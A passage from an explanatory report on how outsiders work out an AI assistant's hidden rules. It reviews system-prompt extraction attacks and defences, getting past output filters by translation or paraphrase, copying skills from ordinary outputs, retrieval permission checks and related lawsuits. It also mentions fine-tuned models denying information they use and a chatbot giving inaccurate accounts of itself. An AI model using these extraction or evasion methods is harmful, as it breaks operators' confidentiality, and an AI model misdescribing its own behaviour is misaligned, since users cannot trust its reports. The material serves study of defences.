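The best test of a supposed rule is whether it predicts new cases, since a rule can easily fit the answers that suggested it. An outsider could write down the expected decision on ten new claims before submitting them. Someone guessing between "pay" and "refer" would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. The rival explanations must predict different decisions on these claims, because ten correct predictions about £500 claims would fit almost any limit.

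### Why asking the assistant does not settle it

An assistant with the £2,400 limit in its system prompt may reveal it when asked, and the outsider must then check that the text is genuine, as with any extracted prompt. The assistant's explanations of its own behaviour are less reliable, because there may be no text for the model to repeat. The experiments on fine-tuned models showed that a model can even deny having information that it is using.

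Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026, *Me, Myself, and π*) showed models one of their own answers and asked which of five wordings of a question had produced it. The models chose correctly 39% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Across several tasks, models predicted their own behaviour somewhat better than other models predicted it, so what models say about their own behaviour has some value as evidence.

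*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to make decisions based on certain preferences could sometimes describe those preferences correctly, although nobody had trained them to do so. The researchers could tell accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones by comparing the model's internal workings when it made a decision and when it described one, which an outsider with black-box access cannot do.

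An assistant's account of itself can be wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, built Lita, a companion chatbot with three kinds of long-term memory, and nine colleagues used it for about a month. Lita's notes about itself described how conversations were changing it. But the logs and source code showed that two of the three memories had never combined new observations with old ones, because the software compared entries by splitting them at spaces and the Japanese entries had no spaces.

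Only one of the nine users agreed that they had changed Lita. But they rated its understanding of their interests at the middle of the scale, although its memory had discarded 73.6% of its observations. If the insurer's assistant says it checks every claim against a fraud database, a customer has no better way than those users did of knowing whether that check ever runs.

An assistant's account is still useful as a guess to test. If the assistant says its limit is £2,400, the outsider can submit claims for £2,400 and £2,500. If it pays the first and refers the second, the outsider has needed two claims instead of six, not counting any repeats to rule out a mistake.

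### Which conclusions deserve more confidence

This list runs from the conclusions that usually deserve the most confidence to those that deserve the least.

1. What the assistant does in cases like those tested. If it has paid several £2,400 claims for burst pipes and referred several for £2,500, the outsider needs hardly any inference to expect the same next time, unless an update intervenes.
2. A cut-off that decides what customers receive. Each well-chosen answer can halve the possibilities, repetition reduces chance errors quickly, and new claims can confirm the result. The figure is only as precise as the gaps between the claims.
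3. That an assistant has changed, or differs from another. The outsider only has to compare answers, and does not need to know what caused the difference.
4. That the insurer's side, and not the underlying model, is responsible for a behaviour. The evidence is strong for a detail that a general model could not supply, such as the name of an internal form. It is weak for tone and general advice, especially if the outsider doesn't know which model to compare.
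5. That a rule does not exist. The outsider may never have submitted a claim that would trigger it.
6. Which component holds a rule. The system prompt, the manual, the fine-tuning or ordinary software could all produce the same decision.
7. Anything that rests only on the assistant's explanation of its own behaviour. It may be right, but the explanation itself gives the outsider no way to tell.
8. The exact wording of a rule, or the reason for it. Where two versions lead to the same behaviour, no number of questions can show which one the insurer wrote.

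## Do confidentiality instructions, output filters and disguised prompts help?

Confidentiality instructions, output filters and disguised prompts make it harder to extract the text of an assistant's hidden instructions. They do much less to stop an outsider working out what those hidden instructions do, because the assistant still has to follow them when it answers customers. Most studies of these defences measured only how much of the text leaked.

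### Telling the assistant to keep quiet

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model not to reveal its instructions. Evidence that this works is mixed. About half of the public applications that leaked their prompts had such a sentence. But *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that adding one greatly weakened every attack it tested, and Das and colleagues also found such instructions effective. Neither study used requests designed to get round the instruction. In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) told two small open models not to disclose their prompts, and the instruction worked in only 18% of cases.

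Wang and colleagues compared three versions of a confidentiality instruction for agent skills. With no defence, plain requests produced an exact copy of the skill file 48% of the time. An instruction at the start of the file cut this to 18%, and repeating it at the end gave 22%. Their own longer version, SkillGuard-5, lists what is confidential and states that no claim of authority by a user changes this. It also treats translations and summaries as disclosure, prescribes a short refusal, and describes the help that the agent should still give. SkillGuard-5 stopped all exact copies, but the agent still revealed much of the file's meaning.

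Yang and colleagues studied three small open models to find out why confidentiality instructions fail. Before producing a token, a model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that sets its influence. The researchers ran 200,000 combinations of system prompt, confidentiality instruction and extraction request on each model. When an attack succeeded, the model typically gave much more weight to the attacker's words than to the instruction, starting with the first token of the reply. The researchers call this attention drift.

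The model turns a raw score z for each token into a weight using exponentials:

weight of token i = e^(z of token i) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

A token whose attention score is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight, so small differences in score become larger differences in weight. The attacker's words had only slightly higher raw scores. Putting the researchers' reported averages into their approximate formula gives the attacker's words about 20% more weight per token on the two Llama models and about 60% more on Mistral. That seems too little to explain why a model would almost ignore an instruction. A few tokens with very high scores may account for the rest, or attention may be only part of the explanation.

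### Screening the questions

A service can also check each message before the model sees it. Wang and colleagues tested a language model as a detector on 120 attempts to obtain a skill and 120 harmless questions about the same skill. It classified all 240 correctly, but the test was probably easy because GPT-5.4 wrote both the harmless questions and the requests on which the attacks were based.

Detectors designed for a different kind of attack do much worse. DataSentinel detects prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions to make an assistant do a different job. Yang and colleagues found that it caught only 38.3% of their extraction requests, many of which ask the model to repeat or analyse earlier text.

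*Proxy Barrier* first sends the message to a second model that is instructed only to repeat it. If the second model does anything else, the message probably contained an instruction strong enough to override the instruction to repeat, and the service blocks it. The reported effectiveness is up to 98.8%.

An outsider can also spread a request over several innocent-looking messages. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a system that examines whole sessions. It links each message to the most similar earlier one, and a small neural network checks for patterns typical of extraction. In tests with long conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack but also flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of harmless messages. At those rates, an insurer that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would block up to 340 of them. AdvGuard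 doesn't cover people who work together through several accounts.

### Screening the answers

The best-known output filter compares the assistant's reply with the hidden text and blocks it if the two share any run of five words. Suppose the insurer's system prompt says "refer claims above £2,400 to staff". The filter would catch a reply that repeats this, but not one that says "anything over £2,400 goes to a colleague". An outsider can therefore get past it just by asking for a translation or a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter of this kind in 2023 and concluded that it could not prevent extraction in general.

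It helps if an output filter compares meanings instead of words, but the comparison has to work in every language the model can write. Jiang and colleagues tried a filter that compared embeddings. Its embedding model was trained mainly on English, so a French translation of the prompt could pass as harmless.

Wang and colleagues combined both approaches in a filter called LAN. It blocks any reply that contains at least 80% of the skill's words, ignoring formatting changes, or that a second language model judges to leak at least 60% of the skill. LAN stopped every exact copy in their main test and blocked no harmless replies. For plain requests, the average share leaked fell from 91% to 5%.

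Their follow-up test, in which the agent translated or reworded the skill, is hard to interpret. According to the results, LAN let through nearly all of these replies, although the second model judged that most of them leaked more than 90% of the skill. LAN should have blocked those replies under its own rule. A filter for exact copies reportedly blocked almost everything, including replies that contained no exact copy. The columns may be mislabelled, so the test doesn't settle how well LAN handles reworded text.

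### When a blocked answer gives the secret away

A filter can leak information by blocking replies. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an email-drafting assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. A filter stopped the assistant from stating the limit, but an outsider could ask it to repeat a sentence containing a guess at the limit, and try different numbers. The assistant repeated the sentence when the guess was far off and returned nothing when it was close. The insurer could create the same problem if it blocked any reply that contained £2,400.

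Jiang and colleagues' solution, PromptKeeper, replaces a suspicious answer instead of refusing. It first measures how probable the reply is when the model has its real prompt:

M = average of log Pr(token | prompt, question, earlier tokens)

The service works out beforehand what values of M are typical of replies written with the prompt and of replies written without it. If a reply's M fits the first group better, PromptKeeper treats the reply as a leak and has the model answer again using a dummy prompt, which is about as long as the real one but contains only general instructions. The outsider gets a normal-looking answer either way and can't tell whether the check found anything.

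The researchers set the tolerance at 5%, so about one leaking reply in 20 would pass. But they modelled leaking replies on the assistant's answers to ordinary questions when it has its real prompt. If customers ask similar questions, the test would presumably replace most of the answers the prompt was meant to shape.

When users requested the text of the system prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, PromptKeeper reduced the similarity between the replies and the true prompt from 91.0 to 73.1 out of 100. This was the best possible result, because the similarity was 73.2 when the model had no system prompt. PromptKeeper needs the probability of every token in a reply, which sellers of closed models often don't provide.

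### Replacing the prompt with something unreadable

Other defences remove the readable prompt. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, but it can also process numbers that don't correspond to any word. The owner can therefore search for numbers that make the model behave as it would with the original prompt. PromptObfuscation puts these numbers at the start of the input, and SysVec adds them in the model's middle layers, so the model has no prompt text to repeat. According to Nayan and colleagues, a related method called ProxyPrompt replaces the prompt with an optimised substitute.

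Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, LeakBench, to test whether such defences still leave the assistant useful. It contains 50 system prompts from public sources, 200 extraction requests for each of three small open models, and about 5,000 ordinary questions. They tested seven existing defences and one of their own, AREA. GPT-4.1 rated, from 1 to 10, how much of the prompt's wording or meaning each reply to an attack gave away, how useful the answers to ordinary questions were, and how closely those answers matched the undefended assistant's.

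The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | What it does | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness | Match with undefended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Insertion | Scatters irrelevant tokens around the prompt | 6.02 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| Repeated Prefix | Puts meaningless repeated text before the prompt | 5.63 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
| Fake Prompt | Adds a decoy instruction for attackers to find | 6.20 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
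| Only Local Lookup | Limits how much text the model may refer to at once | 7.09 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| PromptKeeper | Replaces suspicious answers | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt with learned numbers | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | Adds learned numbers inside the model | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | Keeps the prompt and strengthens a confidentiality instruction | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

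The four defences that only add text kept the assistant useful but leaked a great deal. PromptObfuscation and SysVec leaked almost nothing but made the assistant noticeably worse. Yang and colleagues explain that these two methods learn from a limited set of example answers, which can't cover everything a detailed prompt asks for.

PromptKeeper did poorly on both protection and usefulness here, although its inventors had reported near-perfect protection on the same model. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness to false alarms, because answers to open-ended questions vary much more than PromptKeeper's test assumes.

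AREA was designed to counter attention drift. It keeps the system prompt and adds a confidentiality instruction with a fixed refusal, then eight learned tokens. Training adjusts these tokens so that the model attends more to the instruction, gives the refusal when someone asks for the prompt, and otherwise answers as before. Training takes about nine minutes per prompt on one graphics processor, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for the two replacement methods.

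The result is impressive, but the same team designed AREA and the benchmark. They also tested AREA against an attacker that repeatedly revised its requests, each time keeping those whose replies were closest to the true prompt. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between the replies and the prompt had risen to about 0.67, roughly what an instruction alone had scored in the main comparison. Most of the leaked material was paraphrase. A real outsider couldn't select requests this way without already having the prompt, so this test is close to a worst case.

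PromptObfuscation, SysVec and AREA require access to the model's internal workings, so an insurer that rents a closed model could use them only if the supplier offered them. *PSM* (2025) is meant for such customers. It uses a language model to search for protective text that the owner can append to the prompt, while checking that the assistant stays useful.

### What happens when nobody asks for the text

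Unusually, Jiang and colleagues also tested their defences against ordinary questions, using output2prompt, which reconstructs a system prompt from the answers. The scores below are again for Llama 3.1 8B and measure how similar the reconstruction was to the true prompt, out of 100.

| Defence | Similarity of the reconstruction |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9 |
| Rewriting suspicious questions | 90.9 |
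| Instruction not to disclose | 89.0 |
| PromptKeeper | 85.0 |
| No system prompt at all | 83.0 |

Rewriting the questions made no difference because they contained nothing suspicious to rewrite. The confidentiality instruction barely helped. PromptKeeper worked better because it replaces answers that reflect the prompt. It removed about three quarters of the gap between the undefended assistant and one with no prompt, and about 60% of the gap on Mistral.

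The insurer couldn't rely on a dummy prompt for its claims decisions, because an assistant working from one doesn't have the £2,400 limit. It might refer a £300 claim to staff or promise to pay one for £9,000. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the only way to keep a prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model.

Replacing the prompt with learned numbers has a similar problem. The numbers are supposed to make the model behave exactly as the original prompt did, and if it does, an outsider who submits claims of different sizes will still find the same limit. If the model's behaviour changes, the outsider may get a wrong answer, but so will customers. Yang and colleagues saw such changes when they built three working agents. PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of an agent that mainly had to keep up a persona, but did much worse with one that had many complex rules.

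### Testing the defences against Daydreaming

Tsai and colleagues tested defences against Daydreaming, their method of copying a hidden skill by submitting ordinary tasks. The service already had a detector for suspicious requests, the SkillGuard-5 instruction and a filter for copied text. The researchers added four more defences, one at a time, and made new copies of seven skills from Claude Opus 5 under each. They scored the copies as in their main experiment, by checks passed and tasks completed.

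| Added defence | Checks passed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 28.6% |
| Rewriting the customer's task and adding an instruction not to disclose | 62.1% | 30.8% |
| Filter for shared runs of five words | 36.7% | 30.8% |
| PSM's protective text | 70.7% | 40.0% |
| Shorter public description of the skill | 63.8% | 30.8% |

Only the filter lowered the share of checks passed, from 39.5% to 36.7%. None of the defences lowered both measures. Tsai and colleagues conclude that defences aimed at suspicious requests or copied text don't address information revealed through legitimate work.

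This test is weak evidence for that conclusion. The copies made without any added defence scored below an agent with no skill (56.6%), so there was no benefit for a defence to remove. The apparent improvement under three of the defences seems more likely to come from chance differences between runs, and can't mean that the defences help thieves. Copies made from the same model with the same settings had passed 76.4% of the checks in the main experiment, and a difference of 2.8 points means very little beside a gap that large.

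The test does show that three of the defences did not completely stop the method, because the copies made under them scored above the no-skill level. The main experiment is better evidence of this, because the detector, the instruction and the filter for copied text were on throughout, and the copies still recovered more than a third of the original skills' benefit on the checks, whichever model they came from.

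The records of what each defence did are also more informative than the scores. Rewriting tasks and adding an instruction led the model to refuse eight times, but the service's checks blocked no messages. The outsider's bill for its own model across all seven skills rose from $0.22 to $4.68, which would hardly deter a competitor. The five-word filter removed 18 of 179 replies. Since Daydreaming submits only ordinary tasks, honest customers might lose a similar share of their results.

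### Why the text matters so little

All the filters look for replies that resemble the hidden text in wording or meaning. Suppose a customer claims £2,500 and the insurer's assistant replies, "Thank you, a colleague will be in touch about your claim." The reply shares no words with the rule that produced it and doesn't mention a limit, so a filter has nothing to detect. But a customer who received £2,400 last month for the same kind of damage has learned almost exactly where the limit is. Blocking the reply wouldn't help, because the customer would still notice that the money hadn't arrived.

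Detectors have the same trouble with the claim itself, because it is the kind of message the assistant exists to handle. A detector that examines whole sessions might detect a run of nearly identical claims, as AdvGuard detects repeated extraction attempts, though Nayan and colleagues didn't test this. It would have to distinguish someone searching for the limit from a plumber with a dozen customers whose pipes burst in the same cold week.

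Confidentiality instructions can still slow an outsider down if they stop the assistant from telling customers how far a claim is over the limit. They are best kept general, because Fairoze and colleagues found that an instruction to protect a particular number can leave traces in a model's answers.

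## What do segregation and system design achieve?

Segregation can completely hide a document from a customer by storing it where the assistant can't access it when answering that customer's questions, but it can't hide a rule that the assistant applies to that customer. Careful design can reduce how much each decision reveals about such a rule, usually by making the service slower or its decisions harder to understand.

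### Are system prompts worth hiding?

OWASP advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. Its example is a bank's chatbot with a $5,000 daily transaction limit in the prompt. If the bank's payment software also enforces the limit, a customer who reads the prompt learns only the number. If the limit is enforced only through the prompt, a customer who persuades the model to ignore its instructions can move more than $5,000, even if the prompt never leaked. OWASP therefore recommends keeping passwords, access keys and lists of user permissions out of prompts, and enforcing limits in ordinary software outside the model.

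Willison wrote that system prompts aren't worth protecting, and compared them to the code that a website sends to a visitor's browser, which anyone can read with enough effort. The comment was about output2prompt, a method that Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov built to reconstruct prompts from ordinary answers.

Developers of specialised agents tend to disagree. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*, argue that working out how to connect a system's agents can take a good deal of computing and expert design, and that a rival who learns the connections can copy the system. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-as-API*, give the example of a vendor whose agent encodes months of incident-response experience.

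OWASP and the developers may both be right, because OWASP is considering what an outsider could do with the text, while the developers are considering what it cost to produce. Leaking most of the imaginary insurer's prompt, such as its tone and list of services, would do little harm, because customers see the effects every day. Leaking the £2,400 limit would do more harm, because the insurer relies partly on claimants not knowing it. OWASP's advice implies that the insurer should reduce that reliance, for example by having staff check some small claims at random.

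### Separate documents for separate audiences

In the simplest form of segregation, the public assistant has its own retrieval corpus. The insurer could load policy wordings, claim forms and a list of approved repair firms into this corpus, and keep the claims manual and the paper on flood cover in another that only a staff assistant searches. No customer's question could then retrieve the flood paper, so a test for its presence would fail, as Nguyen and colleagues' test did with retrieval turned off.

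One corpus often has to serve people with different permissions, but search software ranks passages by how well they match the question, whoever is asking. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes a test on 300 documents belonging to three imaginary groups (finance, engineering and legal), in which members of one group asked about another's documents. Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of these questions retrieved at least one passage that the person wasn't entitled to see. With checks built into the search, none did. Another 90 messages, designed to trick the system into ignoring its rules, retrieved forbidden passages 62% to 80% of the time without the checks and never with them. The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search.

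The software has to check permissions before the model receives a passage because, as Mu and colleagues point out, permission rules can hardly constrain a model that already has the text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems. Attackers who adapted their questions recovered protected information in 38% of the studies that measured copied text, but in only 4% of those that measured whether the system blocked access. The comparison is rough, since few of the studies tested such attackers. In the team's own experiment, a filter stopped all word-for-word copying, but an attacker who was allowed three questions recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

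Permission checks are old technology, but researchers have done little to test them in retrieval systems. In the review by Bodea and colleagues, access control scored 0.65 for relevance and 0.17 for maturity, on scales from 0 to 1.

The timing of permission checks also matters. Some databases apply permissions during the search, while others search everything and then discard the forbidden passages. The second approach keeps forbidden text from the model, but forbidden passages can fill the shortlist and push out the ones the user may see. When Arceo and Narsing tested it, the search found 100% of the right passages in a corpus of 100 passages, but only 0.2% in a corpus of 50,000. Such gaps could also reveal information. If a dozen internal papers on flood cover crowded out the public page on the subject, customers might notice that the assistant had suddenly become much worse at answering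 questions about floods.

A refusal can also reveal that a document exists. If the assistant tells a customer that it can't discuss the flood withdrawal paper, she learns that there is one. Zhao and colleagues avoid this with agent skills by returning the same error message for a hidden skill as for one that doesn't exist, although response times may still differ.

*RAG Security and Privacy* proposes a different way to hide a document, which is to add random noise to the scores that the search uses to rank documents. The aim is differential privacy, applied here to documents instead of training records. But a search can never return a document that isn't there, so the definition requires that

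Pr[search returns the document when it is there] ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ

Since δ is tiny, a search that met this standard would almost never find any particular document, so it would be useless. Other methods add the noise at other stages, such as while the model writes its answer. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), privacy controls of this kind commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality.

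### Separate models for separate audiences

Software can check permissions for each document in a corpus, but not for each document used to fine-tune a model, because training blends them all into one set of weights. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) propose that an organisation give a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every document used to train it. They argue that output filters are no substitute, because a filter can't detect whether an answer draws on training documents that the user isn't allowed to see.

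Under this rule, training a model on more documents can mean that fewer people may use it. Suppose all 500 of the insurer's staff can read 100 internal documents, and ten managers among them can read 1,000. The insurer can train a model on 1,000 documents for the ten managers, or on 100 documents for all 500 staff. If nobody specifies an audience, Bhatt and colleagues favour the combination with the most pairs of a document and a permitted reader, which here is the second, with 50,000 pairs against 10,000. Finding the best combination is very hard in a large company, so they start from the groups already in its access lists. Microsoft uses an early version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own data.

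Customers may read only their own chats with the insurer, so under the rule the insurer could not fine-tune its public assistant on any past chats. An outsider could then not use the model to learn what share of customers have low incomes, or whether a particular complaint was in the training data. The insurer could still fine-tune the public assistant on published material and train a separate model for the staff who may read the chats. But the public assistant could no longer learn from how experienced staff handle customers.

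Separate models are also expensive. Arceo and Narsing recommend one shared model with separate documents. This arrangement is safe only if the shared model has not been trained on private data.

### Moving rules into code

The insurer could take the £2,400 limit out of the prompt and put it in ordinary software. The assistant would send it the amount of a claim and get back either "pay" or "refer". The model couldn't recite the limit or tell a customer how far her claim exceeded it, because it would never receive the figure.

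Skill-as-API applies this idea to whole procedures. The code and instructions stay on the owner's machine, and other agents see only a name, a description, and the kinds of input and output. Zhao and colleagues sent ten trick requests to an agent that reviews code, and none of the replies contained its hidden checklist. Ten requests are too few to establish much. As they acknowledge, a model behind the interface could still include its instructions in a reply, whereas a plain program that returns one word could not.

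A confidentiality instruction is weaker because it relies on the model to withhold text it already has. *SEEK* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested one that stopped all the simpler attacks, but a more persistent attack still extracted one of the six protected skills.

Putting a rule in code does not hide its effects. Zhao and colleagues call the copying of a skill from its outputs "a fundamental limit of any callable skill". Code may even make the settlement limit easier to find. Software applies the limit the same way every time, so an outsider wouldn't need to repeat claims to rule out mistakes, provided the assistant passes on the right amounts. The insurer would probably accept this weakness, because the software would also treat customers consistently and nobody could talk the assistant into paying a £9,000 claim.

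### Revealing less with each decision

The outsider can find the limit only if small claims are visibly handled differently from larger ones. Suppose the assistant acknowledged every claim in the same words and the insurer paid every valid claim the next day. The outsider then couldn't tell which claims staff had checked, as long as staff finished within the day and asked no extra questions.

This works because the limit determines who examines a claim and doesn't affect how much the customer receives. It wouldn't work for a £1,000 cap on jewellery payments, because anyone who claimed £1,500 and received £1,000 would see the cap. Honest customers would also wait a day for money they could have had in an hour, and speed is one of the main reasons to automate small claims.

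Random checks are cheaper. If the insurer sent one small claim in ten to staff at random, a referral would no longer prove that a claim was above the limit. But an outsider could still find the limit almost as quickly by submitting a second, similar claim, because if both were below the limit, they would both be referred only one time in 100. The checks would be more useful as a deterrent, because someone who knew the limit and inflated a claim to £2,350 would still face a one in ten chance of scrutiny.

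Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how often outsiders can query a system and adding randomness to its outputs, but leave both to future work. A limit on near-identical requests should work best where each request is hard to make, as an insurance claim is. Hypothetical questions are easy to ask, so the insurer should stop its assistant from predicting how the insurer would decide an imaginary claim. A cap of five claims a month per account would obstruct the plumber who handles hundreds of customers' paperwork, while a fraud ring with ten policies could stay below it. Services that sell an agent's work are less able to set limits, because a busy business customer might send as many tasks in a day as Daydreaming needed to copy a skill.

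### Hiding the working

An execution trace made it easier for Tsai and colleagues to copy hidden skills. Customers use traces to check the work, so *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) rewrites them instead of withholding them. A language model reads the hidden skill and lists its key details, such as formulas and thresholds, and a person removes duplicates. The model then replaces those details in the trace with general descriptions, so "policy is 19 days old, below the 60-day threshold" might become "checked the age of the policy". The final answer, the tool names and the order of the steps stay the same.

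The test covered 75 long tasks in areas such as DNA analysis and code review. Other agents learned from the traces in three ways, such as writing their own skill from them. The table shows the average share of each task's steps that the agents got right.

| What the agents had | Steps right |
|---|---|
| No skill | 68.0% |
| Lessons from redacted traces | 65.5% to 67.5% |
| Lessons from unedited traces | 71.8% to 73.7% |
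| The original skill | 76.5% |

The redacted traces kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the evidence that an auditor would want, such as tool names and final answers, but about 29% of the key details also remained. Redaction was less effective on the hardest tasks, where agents that wrote a skill from redacted traces gained about three quarters as much benefit as from unedited ones. The tests also covered only people who read traces, whereas a customer who can choose tasks and see the results can learn from those as well.

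MIRAGE, a defence by He and colleagues, uses decoys to hide how a system's agents are connected. The agents exchange messages as usual, but MIRAGE edits any of their intermediate work that the customer could see. Software first draws a false diagram of the connections. A language model then adds remarks that suggest the false connections, and MIRAGE rewords passages that would reveal the real ones.

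MIRAGE was tested against CIA, Wu and colleagues' attack for inferring such connections. In one set of systems, CIA's AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68 with MIRAGE, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 when the defence was an added instruction or markers around the user's text. The attack still did better than guessing, and an outsider who expected decoys might learn more. MIRAGE only slightly reduced the systems' accuracy at their tasks, but decoys give customers a false account of how a system reached its answer, which would be hard to defend to an auditor. If the insurer's assistant sends only a decision and a sum of money, it shows no working that decoys would need to disguise.

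Confidential details can also spread between agents during ordinary teamwork. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) built a filter called RECONS that looks for protected details in a system's messages, checks whether the recipient may have each one, and masks only those it may not. RECONS cut the rate of unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%. In 95.5% of the remaining leaks, the filter had failed to detect the detail. Masking every sensitive detail lowered the rate slightly further, to 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of the disclosures recipients were entitled to, compared with 94.1% for RECONS.

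The insurer could put such a filter between its fraud agent and the agent that writes to customers. But with a 29% failure rate, the filter is too unreliable to protect anything important. It would be safer for the fraud agent to send only "pay" or "refer" and keep its reasons in a record that the other agent can't read.

### The cost to customers and auditors

If the assistant misreads a claim for £250.00 as £25,000 and tells the customer only that a colleague will be in touch, she cannot spot the mistake. The insurer could show her the facts it recorded about her claim, such as the amount, the date and the documents received, without showing what it compared them with. Staff and official auditors could see the full record.

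Independent checks are harder to protect. A journalist who wants to know whether the assistant treats customers in poor areas worse would submit many claims that differ only in postcode. A cap on near-identical requests would block this test as well as searches for the settlement limit. The insurer could exempt approved researchers, but it would then be choosing who investigates it.

### What the insurer would still reveal

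This table applies the most suitable measures to the insurer's secrets.

| Secret | Measure | What an outsider could still learn from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to drop flood cover | Keep the paper in the staff corpus | Nothing until the assistant starts to apply the change |
| Names of approved repair firms | None, because customers need them | The names, and which towns have no firm |
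| Rates paid to those firms | Keep them in the staff corpus | Nothing, unless the assistant quotes repair costs |
| Share of customers on low incomes | Don't fine-tune the public assistant on chats | Very little |
| £2,400 limit | Move it into code and pay all valid claims on the same timetable | The limit, if small claims still go through faster |
| Signs that trigger a fraud check | Move them into code and use the same wording for every referral | Which claims lead to a request for more evidence |

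The signs that trigger a fraud check are the hardest to hide, because the insurer often has to ask the claimant for the evidence. If it asks for proof of purchase whenever a policy is less than 60 days old, people with new policies will eventually notice. It could hide the trigger by asking every claimant for proof, but then all honest claimants would have to find receipts to keep secret a rule that affects very few of them.

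## Has this happened to real organisations, and is it lawful?

In 2025 OpenEvidence, an American company whose AI assistant answers doctors' medical questions, sued three competitors, alleging that they had tried to extract the assistant's hidden instructions. All three suits ended without a ruling on whether such extraction is theft of a trade secret. Copied applications are common in assistant stores, but there is no publicly confirmed case of someone reconstructing an organisation's confidential process from its assistant's ordinary answers. Such reconstruction is probably lawful in the United States and the European Union if the outsider gained access honestly and had not agreed to a contract that forbids it.

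### OpenEvidence against Pathway

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets*, filed in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025, accuses Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, of trying to obtain OpenEvidence's system prompt. According to the complaint, a co-founder of Pathway opened an account in September 2024 using the identification number of a medical professional in Florida. In November he allegedly sent dozens of messages that mixed medical questions with requests for the assistant's instructions. Some asked how to make another AI answer the same way.

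OpenEvidence sued Pathway for theft of trade secrets, unauthorised computer access, breach of contract, bypassing copyright protections and unfair competition. It asked the court to order the destruction of any Pathway product derived from its secrets. But it could not show that Pathway had learned anything. It alleged this only "on information and belief", which lawyers use for something the plaintiff suspects but does not know first-hand.

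Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat in which the assistant kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Pathway said its co-founder, a Canadian doctor with no American identification number, had registered under his own name. It also accused OpenEvidence's staff of doing much the same on Pathway's service, saying an engineer had posed as a doctor.

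Pathway also argued that anyone could have typed the same messages into OpenEvidence's public version without an account. This argument is less persuasive because, according to the complaint, the general public can ask only two questions a week. At that rate, two dozen messages would have taken 12 weeks.

The court never decided who was right. Doximity, a larger company that OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again but planned to pursue the allegations in another suit. The third suit, against Veracity Health, was settled that autumn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

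OpenEvidence's suit against Doximity went further. Doximity denied the accusations and countersued for defamation and false advertising. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim but continued with the claims for computer access and breach of contract, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*). In January 2026 the judge allowed both sides' claims to proceed. The companies settled in October (何, 2026; Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*) and asked the court to dismiss all claims permanently. That very probably ends the Pathway dispute too, since Doximity now owns Pathway.

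### Copies in assistant stores

Copying is easier to find in the stores where people publish assistants. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (2024) compared applications on six platforms and counted 9,575 cases of cloning. In a sample of the clones, 4.9% did something malicious, such as phishing.

The count is based on similarity between applications, so it cannot show how anyone made the copies. Most people who wanted a copy would presumably ask the application for its prompt, since most of the public applications that Yang and colleagues tested disclosed theirs. Someone could also rebuild a prompt from ordinary answers or imitate the public description. Some of the similar pairs may not be copies, because two people who each write an assistant for polishing job applications will probably give it much the same instructions.

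### Why a copy made from behaviour is hard to notice

OpenEvidence found the messages it complained about by searching its records, where they were easy to recognise because they mentioned the prompt. Even so, it did not do this analysis until December 2024, weeks after the chat. If Pathway had asked only about drug doses and side effects and studied the answers, its questions would have looked like any doctor's.

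The finished copy would also be hard to recognise. Tsai and colleagues made copies of hidden skills that worked fairly well but contained almost none of the originals' numbers. If a competitor of the imaginary insurer launched a claims assistant that asked for the same evidence in the same order, the insurer could not easily tell whether the competitor had copied its procedure or hired someone with the same experience. An organisation that found out might keep quiet, because a lawsuit would make the weakness public. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody does this.

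The best-known allegations of copying from ordinary answers concern distillation, training one model on another's outputs. The OpenEvidence complaint cites OpenAI's statement in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation copies a model's general abilities rather than an organisation's working procedures.

### Testing whether another service uses your prompt

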